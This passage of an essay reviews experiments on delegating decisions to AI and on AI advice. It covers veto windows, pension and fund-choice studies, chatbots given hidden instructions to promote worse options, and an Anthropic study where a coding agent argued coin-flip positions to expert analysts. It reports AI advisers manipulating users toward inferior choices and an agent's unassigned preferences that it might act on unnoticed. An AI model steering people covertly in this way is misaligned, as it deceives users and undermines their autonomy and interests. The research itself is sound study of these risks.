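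Other work suggests that mistaken beliefs affect which AI people choose. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between two AI agents that would decide for them, one using their written instructions and the other using data on their choices. About 82 percent picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but many were wrong about which was better. People with such mistaken beliefs would probably delegate differently if they saw the agents' track records.

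Better results may not persuade everyone to delegate, though. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses an experiment with a collective-risk game, in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when people delegated to programmed agents, yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. A wish for control could explain this preference, but the review notes that the gains were very unequal, which may also explain it. A player can reasonably dislike an arrangement that helps the group but leaves her with less than the others.

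Before the games, players who later preferred to have no AI rated their confidence at 3.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.00 to 4.25 among those who later preferred one of the three kinds of help. The difference is small relative to its margin of error, but it doesn't support the idea that people refuse AI help because they overrate themselves.

### Overriding and the veto window

Zhu and colleagues argue that overriding the AI isn't always a mistake, because small, even trades can show that a person is trustworthy and willing to return a favour, which may help them later in a working relationship. A person who answers to an employer for a deal also has good reason to check what the AI proposes.

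People seem drawn to even trades. In Qian and colleagues' study, the typical accepted offer gave one chip for each chip requested, although the players were anonymous strangers. Some said they had tried to be fair, but swapping equal numbers is also an easy rule to follow in a complicated game. Equal numbers of chips don't necessarily bring equal gains. Neither Maya nor Tom can see that she gains 80 cents more than he does in the four-for-four swap.

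The experiment didn't measure trust, and its games were too short for a good reputation to be worth much. The argument is stronger where people deal with each other for years. A shop owner who offers a supplier better terms than the AI recommends may be deciding well, because she may need a favour from that supplier later, but the chip game would measure only the money she gave up.

Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, meant to combine the delegate's results with some of the control that users have with the adviser. The AI would display its trade and its reasons, wait for a set time, and then go ahead unless the user objected. In their sample design, the wait is 5 to 30 seconds, with a default of 15. The user would also set limits in advance, such as a minimum expected gain, a maximum number of chips per trade and colours that the AI must never give away. A separate program would check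 every offer against those limits, because a language model might not keep to them.

The researchers haven't tested a veto. If the adviser did poorly because people filtered its advice, a veto might bring back some of that filtering, since people could block the bold offers they would otherwise have trimmed. If the filtering mattered less, as the trading figures suggest, a veto might do little harm. The researchers also warn that users who feel they must check every trade will lose much of the benefit of delegating.

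Users may also stop checking what the AI does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they watched AI agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. Similarly, an investor who has a limited time to veto each of the AI's trades may, when tired, let through a trade that she would have stopped when rested.

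*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) proposes a different safeguard: people hand over the work but choose points where the AI needs their approval. A veto window lets a trade go ahead if the investor doesn't respond, whereas an approval point holds it back. A veto window might suit a small monthly adjustment to her portfolio, which she can easily reverse. She would be better off with an approval point before the AI moves the money for her roof.

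## Investment experiments that varied the adviser or the advice

Players in the chip game chose when to use the AI, so its effect on their scores could not be separated from differences between people who use AI and people who don't. Studies of real investors face the same difficulty. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors, 54 percent of whom had used AI to get investment information. If the AI users hold riskier portfolios than the rest, using AI may have led them to take more risk, or people who like risk may also like trying new tools.

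Researchers can assign advice at random so that each group has roughly equal numbers of risk-takers, cautious people and people with large savings. Savers can still ignore the advice, but the comparison remains valid as long as researchers analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to.

Random assignment can't show whether savers who followed the advice did better than those who refused it, because savers choose whether to follow it after they are assigned. Without a third group that gets no advice, random assignment shows only how one recommendation compares with another.

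### A bold or a cautious pension portfolio

Choi and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55. All belonged to workplace pension plans in which savers choose their own investments and bear the risk. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risks. Participants then saw an AI's portfolio beside their own and could revise theirs. Their bonus, from 500 to 30,000 won, depended on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

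Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo with 60 percent of the money in products graded high or very high risk. The other half saw one from GPT-4o with 20 percent in such products. Both models were given the same table as the participants. Half of each group also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

Pass-through, the share of the difference between the two recommendations that reached people's final portfolios, was 37 percent. For someone with $20,000, the bold recommendation put $8,000 more in high-risk products than the cautious one, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by about $2,700. 81 percent of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95 percent moved towards the recommendation they had seen, about halfway on average, and most also made changes that the AI hadn't suggested.

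To see whether the advice affected the quality of the portfolios, Choi and colleagues compared their Sharpe ratios, meaning the extra return an investor can expect, above that of a safe product, for each unit of volatility. The safest product in the experiment returned about 0.83 percent a year. The product table and the recommended weights imply these figures:

| Recommendation | Expected return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
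|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.85% | 3.32% | 0.61 |
| Bold | 5.98% | 9.58% | 0.54 |

The bold portfolio had about twice the expected return but nearly three times the volatility. Savers randomly shown it finished with an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher than the other group's and volatility 2.1 points higher. The two groups' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, didn't detectably differ. Whether the extra return was worth the extra risk depends on a saver's age, other savings and tolerance for risk, and the models had no information about any of these.

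The experiment can't show whether the advice was better than no advice, because every participant received some. Their first portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.48, lower than that of either recommended portfolio, and the average rose slightly after they revised their choices. But people may improve a portfolio on a second look even without advice. The gain also disappears if the products' returns are assumed to have a correlation of 0.2, which is the same assumption that makes the bold recommendation the better one.

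The written rationales had no detectable effect. Pass-through was 32 percent without a rationale and 41 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Given the margin of error, a rationale might add 20 points or nothing.

Choi and colleagues' data also show how comparing followers with refusers can mislead. Twenty-seven percent of participants said that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3 percent. Those who were wrong revised as much as everyone else but closed only 14 percent of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. So people who follow advice closely may also judge their own portfolios more accurately, which alone could improve their results. The researchers asked the question after the task, though, so some participants may have been defending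 their choice.

The experiment took place in spring 2024, and current models might recommend quite different portfolios. The researchers gave each model the same request 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16. A saver who asked either model twice could easily have received two different plans for her pension. People may also respond differently to today's chatbots, since the participants saw a fixed column of percentages and couldn't ask the AI questions.

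### Two funds, one always worse

Choi and colleagues couldn't say which of their savers had chosen well, because neither recommendation was right for everyone. Greubel and colleagues designed a choice that does have a right answer. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees:

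- Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9 percent of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3 percent of the final value.

Take an investor who puts in 40 units per period. With Fund A, 38 units of each purchase reach the index and she keeps 91 percent of whatever they become, so she ends up with 0.91 × 38 = 34.58 units multiplied by the index's growth. With Fund B she gets 0.97 × 34 = 32.98 units multiplied by the same growth. Fund A therefore pays her more whether the index soars or collapses. If she invests x units per period, Fund A is better whenever

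0.91(x − 2) > 0.97(x − 6)

which simplifies to x < 66.7. Anyone investing up to 66 units should choose A, and anyone investing 67 or more should choose B. Economists call the worse fund "dominated", and no taste for risk or safety can justify choosing it.

Some investors chose between two funds on their own. Others could first chat with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had hidden instructions to promote one randomly chosen fund. A third group used the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Two more groups had human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The advisers were ordinary participants in one group and people who worked as financial advisers in the other.

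| Adviser | Investors | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Of the 300 investors who chose alone, 63.7 percent picked the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. In both cases, it was more persuasive than ordinary participants. The sample of financial advisers is too small to show clearly whether the chatbot was also more persuasive than they were.

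Telling investors about the bank's interest did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence. But the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that the bank might profit but not from which fund, though a wary investor could have guessed that it was the one the chatbot recommended. A notice that the bank earns £2.50 if you choose Fund A might work better, but an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which Greubel and colleagues cite, gives some reason for doubt. In that experiment, explicit sponsorship labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell sponsored products.

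Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, out of total earnings of about £4.46. Few people would do the two multiplications needed to compare the fees for so little money, so the results may exaggerate how readily they would follow a chatbot with their life savings. But fee differences are easy to overlook in real life too. Someone who invested all 100 units in the worse fund ended up with 2.2 percent less money, which would be a substantial loss on a large pension.

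Investors showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. If the neutral chatbot never drove anyone away from the fund it promoted, it won over about 65 percent of the people who would have chosen wrongly alone and misled about 46 percent of those who would have chosen correctly. In the terms that Schemmer and colleagues use, r was about 0.65 and s about 0.54, which add up to 1.19. When ordinary participants gave the advice, the same calculation gives 0.45 and 0.77, which add up to 1.22. People seem to have been about equally discerning with both kinds of adviser, but the chatbot swayed more of them, toward both right and wrong choices.

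On these figures, access to the chatbot raises the average investor's chance of choosing well only if the chatbot promotes the better fund more than about 55 percent of the time. An honest chatbot should easily exceed that rate. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model which fund was better without telling it to promote either, it answered correctly in 99 percent of tests, so the poor choices came from the instruction to promote a particular fund.

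People who should have chosen Fund A gained the most from good advice. On their own, 28 percent of them chose it, compared with 74 percent when the neutral chatbot recommended it. Among those who should have chosen Fund B, 88 percent did so on their own, but only 48 percent did when the neutral chatbot promoted Fund A. Greubel and colleagues conclude that even investors who choose well on their own are susceptible to biased AI advice, and they doubt that financial literacy alone is enough protection.

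That conclusion is a little too strong, because about 72 percent of the investors who should have chosen A also picked B when they were alone. Many people in both groups may have been using a rule of thumb such as "take the lower percentage fee", which gave one group the right answer by chance. The chatbot could clearly persuade people to abandon a rule of thumb, but it is less certain whether it could have misled someone who had done the calculation.

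It's also unclear why the chatbot was so persuasive. Investors exchanged about as many messages with human advisers as with the chatbot, and both kinds of adviser mostly talked about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's side of the conversations 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness on average, and the humans' side 4.7. Those ratings could be biased because GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbot's messages, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors always knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so some of the chatbot's advantage may have come from that knowledge.

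Greubel and colleagues propose that firms shouldn't recommend a product that never pays more than an available alternative with the same benefits, unless they record a reason specific to the client. This rule would protect investors who never notice a conflict of interest, and a simple program could enforce it. But it would catch only clear-cut cases. It wouldn't have blocked either of the Korean portfolios, since one offered more return and the other less risk.

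### Advisers with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested hidden objectives in longer conversations. PNAS published a revised version in September 2026. The 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about either purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or personal troubles, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

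Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI adviser. One adviser had instructions to serve the participant. A second had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established persuasion tactics.

In the purchase scenarios, about 60 percent of participants switched to an inferior option after talking to either adviser with a hidden objective. For the honest adviser, the preprint reports that share as 28 percent in one place and 36 percent in another. About 32 percent switched to the best option after talking to the honest adviser, compared with about 5 percent for the other two. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published version, reports that the odds of preferring the inferior option increased roughly five to eight times.

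The persuasion tactics did not reliably add to the effect, but they may have made the adviser's motives easier to detect. Among people who discussed purchases with the third adviser, 29 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 percent for the second adviser and none for the honest one. Even so, 79 percent called the third adviser helpful, compared with 87 percent for the second and 97.5 percent for the honest one.

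Participants in this experiment did not spend real money, and the advisers had their personality profiles, which an ordinary shopping assistant might lack. More than a quarter of people switched to an inferior option after discussing purchases with the honest adviser, so some may have disagreed with the researchers about which option was best. The difference between the advisers' results is better evidence than any single percentage, because participants did not choose their adviser.

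Hidden objectives also bear on whether a decision is one's own. For Frankfurt, someone who happily picks the promoted fitness tracker makes her own decision, because she endorses the desire she acts on. Dworkin would look at how she came to have that desire, which was partly because the adviser hid its purpose. The imaginary bank's customers are harder to judge. They knew that somebody stood to gain from their choice and followed the advice anyway, so there is a stronger case for calling their decisions their own, even though those decisions were no better.

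### What people say they prefer and what moves them

Investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Most of the people it misled would have been unlikely to complain, so a bank that judged its chatbot only by customer satisfaction could easily miss the bad advice.

People's general opinions of AI advice are also a poor guide to how they use it. *Me vs. the machine?* asked 283 people whether they would prefer AI or human advice on ten topics, including finance, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 63, and respondents leaned towards AI only for technology and software. Based on those answers, one would expect people to discount a chatbot's investment tips.

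*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments, with 1,176 people and real payments, in which participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one of the experiments could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see a recommendation from it.

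Research on ethical advice fits this explanation, at least in part. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people preferred the AI's advice on 27 percent of dilemmas at first and on 47 percent after seeing evidence of its quality. When the researchers didn't disclose who had written the advice, the figure was 54 percent, so some of the reluctance came from knowing that an AI had written it.

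Kappes and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in three investment experiments. People preferred human advice, but they moved as far towards AI advice as towards human advice. Antipov (2026) puts the number of participants at 1,250 in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report on the work. The two sets of experiments had different results on whether AI advice has more influence than human advice or the same amount. But preferring human advisers did not stop AI advice from influencing people who saw it in either set. An investor who says she would never let a chatbot choose her funds may avoid chatbots' influence by not using them. If her bank's app shows her an AI recommendation, though, her dislike may make little difference.

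People can also think highly of an AI adviser without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. On average, they gave £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could all be due to chance.

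People may still have followed the chatbot's advice. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, and human advisers suggested £35.90, so people could have followed either faithfully and given almost the same amounts. Maier and colleagues randomised the adviser but let each adviser decide what to say, so the experiment compares two sources of similar advice. To find out how far people follow either source, researchers would also have to randomise the recommended amount, as Choi and colleagues did with portfolios.

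The chatbot's suggestions were moderate partly because it adapted to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it affirmed the person's plan 87 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, so it had less opportunity to change people's minds.

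*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, in which the AI tended to favour whatever people were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, because it also contained useful information. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, its advice moved people less.

### When going part of the way helps

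The Korean savers who revised their choices moved about halfway toward the advice on average. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the advice is bad and whether a person can tell. Suppose an investor plans to hold 30 percent of her pension in shares, when 40 percent would suit her best. She can't tell whether she has an unbiased tool, which recommends 40 percent, or one that earns commission on share funds and recommends 80.

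| | Distance from her best choice with the honest tool | Distance with the biased tool |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the advice | 10 points | 10 points |
| She goes half way | 5 points | 15 points |
| She follows it fully | 0 points | 40 points |

To keep the average distance small, she should go half way when the chance that the tool is biased is between one in six and one in two. If the chance is lower, she should follow the advice fully, and if it is higher, she should ignore the advice. Going half way cuts the damage from the biased tool from 40 points to 15, but it also loses her half the benefit of the honest one.

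Regularly moving only half way towards the advice protects an investor less if the seller knows she does this, because the seller can exaggerate the advice to compensate. If she plans to hold 30 percent in shares and a broker wants her to hold 60, the broker can recommend 90. She will end up at 60 while believing that she has resisted.

When two funds each charge a fixed fee on every purchase, splitting money between them can be worse than following bad advice, because the investor pays both fees. Greubel and colleagues made people pick one fund, but suppose an investor with 100 units per period could put 50 into each. She would get 0.91 × 48 + 0.97 × 44 = 86.36 units multiplied by the index's growth, compared with 89.18 from the worse fund alone and 91.18 from the better one.

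Following only part of the advice protects an investor much better when she has a reason for refusing the rest. She doesn't have to distrust the tool in general. If she accepts a recommended fund but keeps back the money for her roof, she gives up nothing useful, because the tool had no information about the roof. She can also work out the fees on two funds and reject the worse one outright, however persuasive the chatbot's case for it is.

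Being able to override an AI doesn't provide such reasons. In an earlier experiment, Asparouhova and colleagues tested whether people must give up control to get better performance. They found no less mispricing when people used algorithms than when they traded manually, whether or not people could stop the algorithms. The experiment provides little evidence about how much money people gain or lose by overriding an algorithm.

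People may also start refusing advice for a bad reason. In Merkle's experiments, seeing interim returns weakened people's preference for the AI's advice, because the returns distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. An investor who stops following a good tool after one losing month has become more selective, but she is reacting mostly to luck. Learning that the tool earns a commission on what it recommends would be a better reason to stop, because the commission could also bias its next recommendation.

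## Experiments on judgement calls with no single right answer

Greubel and colleagues could score their investors' choices as right or wrong because one fund always paid more than the other. Many choices have no single right answer. For example, an investor with 20,000 dollars could reasonably pay down her mortgage or buy a fund of shares. If an AI tool recommends paying down the mortgage, following the advice isn't overreliance and buying the fund isn't underreliance, because neither option is wrong.

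Researchers can still find out how much the tool influenced her choice. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 100 such investors, and the tool argues for the mortgage on heads and the fund on tails. If the tool has no influence, about 50 investors will choose the option it argued for. If 80 do, the tool must have swayed many of them, because the coin toss is unrelated to their finances.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method on professional data analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

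### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

All 50 analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Their task concerned a fictional farming cooperative where about 40 percent of members had enrolled in a voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. Extending it would be worthwhile if the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent.

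The board hadn't defined productivity, and the analysts also had to make three other choices, each between two defensible options. Any of these four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the answer. The analysts then recommended a policy.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each of the four choices and for the recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to raise each decision when the analysis reached it and to make the strongest case for the assigned option that the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin tosses or the instructions.

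Across the four choices, participants took the agent's side 86 percent of the time. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the rate for each choice.

| Choice | The two options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or per dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count bigger producers more | 90% |
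| Comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Herdagdelen and colleagues' main measure is how much the agent's side changed the probability that an analyst chose a given option. The change was 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 83. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, 72 percent of the choices would have gone whichever way the agent leaned. The other 28 percent would have been the same regardless, and the coin put the agent on the matching side for about half of those. Adding that 14 percent to the 72 gives the 86 percent of choices that matched the agent's side.

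In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent then disagreed, compared with 6 percent of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then gave it to the agent to carry out. The agent wrote the code but argued for a different option on two choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

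### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent's side had much less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when it favoured closing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). That misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it doesn't show that the agent had no influence. Based on the p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 35 points. The researchers also estimated that the agent's side raised by 23 points the share of analysts who recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate, but that figure is even less certain (p = 0.110).

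The analysts had little left to judge when they reached the recommendation, because it depended on whether their estimate cleared the board's threshold, and the agent had already shaped that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82 percent is rough because there were so few analysts, but an effect of this kind is hard to avoid when each choice moves the estimate by several points and the threshold is only 3 or 4.

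An investor could lose control of a decision in the same way. Suppose she asks an agent to compare two funds and plans to make up her own mind. The agent has to decide how many years to compare and whether to measure risk by volatility or by the largest fall. The options are all reasonable, but the choice among them might change which fund ranks first. She then picks the top-ranked fund from the finished table, without any advice on which to pick.

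This also makes it hard to tell from a conversation who decided what. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. The classifier attributed about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, to users. A transcript can show who stated a decision, but not what that person would have decided if the agent had favoured a different option.

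### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts answered questions about why they had picked each option over the other, without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their choices accurately. But 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

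They also rated their confidence in their conclusion from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). The agent's opinions had been chosen by coin flip, but analysts who followed it on all four choices were about as confident (71 on average) as those who went against it at least once (73).

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report by KIberblick, claims in its headline that the experts followed the agent without noticing, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An analyst asked why she counted every farm equally can properly answer with the argument for doing so, wherever she first heard it. Nearly half of the analysts also did not call the recommendation more their own than the agent's, so many seem to have known that the agent had contributed a lot. However, KIberblick reports that none of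 them suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its opinions.

An older experiment on estate agents, described in The Transmitter, is better evidence that experts can fail to notice an influence or refuse to admit it. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, were swayed by the prices as much as the students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

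The analysts' survey shows that people's accounts of a decision can leave out much of what shaped it. A manager reading the analysts' written reasons would find sensible arguments, most with no sign of the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### Persuaded or just going along?

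An analyst might have followed the agent because its argument convinced her or because agreeing was less trouble. The difference matters for autonomy, but Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open.

Some of the evidence suggests that analysts simply went along with the agent. KIberblick reports that on 39 percent of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77 percent, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a side, and the researchers think many analysts had no view at that point. On the other hand, the agent's arguments were honest, and people remembered them. But the survey asked for reasons, and people already had the agent's, so repeating an argument doesn't prove that it had persuaded them.

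Even if the agent persuaded every analyst it moved, the result is still odd, because the agent usually won whichever of the two opposite cases it argued. An analyst it convinced to give bigger producers more weight would probably have counted every farm equally if the coin had landed the other way, and she would have had good reasons for that too. Her reasons explain why the option was acceptable, but not why she picked it over the other one.

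That may not matter when a person has no preference. If two statistical methods seem equally good to her, she loses nothing by letting an adviser choose. But the choice of weights, which a coin toss settled for most of these reports, isn't only technical. Weighting by production makes gains on large farms count for more than gains on small ones, and the members of a cooperative might well care about that.

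Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some analysts an agent that picks an option and carries it out without arguing for it. If those analysts kept the agent's option just as often, persuasion would be unlikely to be the main cause.

### An agent with instructions to take a side

The experiment shows how much influence a coding agent can have when it is told to argue for a randomly chosen option. Nobody gives an agent that instruction in ordinary use, so its usual influence may be smaller. According to KIberblick, the researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

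This is milder than the steering Sabour and colleagues tested. According to Nonalgorithmic, the inferior options in their shopping scenarios included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The analysts' agent promoted only options that an expert could defend. People who followed it didn't choose badly, so a reviewer looking only for mistakes would find none.

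Agents also have preferences that nobody assigned to them. When the researchers ran the agent without a side to argue for, it settled on the same five options in 91 percent of runs. An agent with no assigned side might argue for its preferences less forcefully than the agent in the experiment did, or act on them without saying so, which an analyst could easily miss.

If everyone uses the same agent, these preferences will push them all in the same direction. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, says the researchers warn of a false consensus among teams using one model. Suppose a board hires three analysts, each equally likely to choose either of two measures when working alone. All three will agree 25 percent of the time. If they all use an agent that favours one measure, and each follows it 86 percent of the time, they will agree about 64 percent of the time. The board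 may take this as strong confirmation, though most of the agreement comes from the shared agent.

The experiment was also limited to a single task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming. An agricultural economist with a settled view on how to measure yield might have been harder to persuade. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional analysis experience. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

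Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan late, after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and it works best before any data come in. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is too large to depend on details of the analysis, but it is a reason for caution about the weaker results. Still, if the team had adjusted the plan to suit the data, they probably would not have ended up with p = 0.069 on the recommendation.

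### The analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the same task but chose not to use AI. According to 新智元, a blind review of all the reports found errors of method or coding serious enough to invalidate the estimate in 6 of those 11, compared with 3 of the 50 from analysts with the agent. The median analyst took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. IT之家 gives the same times and error rates.

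If both groups were equally prone to serious errors, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 times. But this doesn't show that the agent prevented errors, because the 11 analysts who worked without it chose to do so. People who turn down a coding agent may be more out of practice, or less interested in doing an online task well, and might have made more errors even with its help. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, because with only 11 people, the true error rate for analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent.

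The comparison still matters because the reviewers looked for plain errors, while the agent's leanings affected choices between defensible options. An analyst who works alone to protect her independence may make all four choices herself but get a wrong estimate because of a bug, whereas an analysis with sound code and the agent's choices at least answers a reasonable question.

It might be best for people to make the choices themselves and let the agent write the code. No group in the experiment was told to work that way, but a smaller study offers some support. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke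 the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so differences in skill may explain part of the pattern. Still, the study is evidence against taking the 3-in-50 error rate to mean that people can safely delegate everything.

### Making the choices visible

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. They also want people to see where a choice arises and to state their own assumptions. They add that organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as proof of independent judgement. They think organisations should decide which choices need independent judgement and allow time for them.

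In the 38 cases where analysts spoke first, the side the agent took still made a difference of 53 points, compared with 72 across all the choices. Speaking first may have helped a little, or the analysts who did so may have held firmer views, but most of those the agent contradicted still gave in. Experiments that randomly assign some people to answer first are a better test of what asking first achieves.

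Turner proposes standing instructions that make the agent list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to be able to say how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. The cooperative's data allowed 16 combinations of the four choices, few enough for an agent to run them all. This approach wouldn't depend on the analyst's ability to resist a good argument. If 15 of the 16 estimates cleared the board's threshold, the choices would hardly matter. If only 8 did, the analyst could show the board which choices decided the result and ask which farms and what kind of productivity it cared about.

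### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

The analysts could not choose their agent, but people who ask a chatbot about a personal dilemma can look for one that shares their values. An adviser can share someone's values and still recommend the opposite of what that person would do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people prefer an adviser that shares their values or one that recommends what they would do.

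The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers assumed that participants would favour the option that matched whichever value had scored higher in their questionnaire.

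Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma. Suppose a parent who puts care for others above achievement has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children:

- The first adviser recommends time with the children, because being present is how one cares for them.
- The second also recommends time with the children, but because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger job later.
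- The third recommends the promotion, because the extra money will help care for the children.

When participants chose which of three advisers to consult, 40 percent of the time they picked the one that shared their reason but recommended the opposite decision. The reported differences imply about 31 percent for the adviser that matched both their reason and their decision, and 29 percent for the one that matched only their decision. With no preference, each adviser would get 33 percent, so the tendency is real but modest.

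One possible explanation is that people learn more from an adviser who starts from what they care about and reaches a conclusion they hadn't considered. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. A parent who scores high on caring for others may want the promotion anyway, in which case the "opposing" adviser agreed with them. Some people who seemed to prefer disagreement may therefore have preferred the adviser who agreed with them.

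Reasons that appeal to a user's own values also offer little protection against steering, because the same value can be used to justify opposite decisions. To build the advisers, the researchers had a language model justify each decision in every dilemma using each of the two values, and human readers could usually identify both the value and the recommendation. A broker's chatbot that knew an investor cared most about her family's security could likewise recommend a cautious fund because her family can't afford a loss, or a risky one because her family will need the money to grow.

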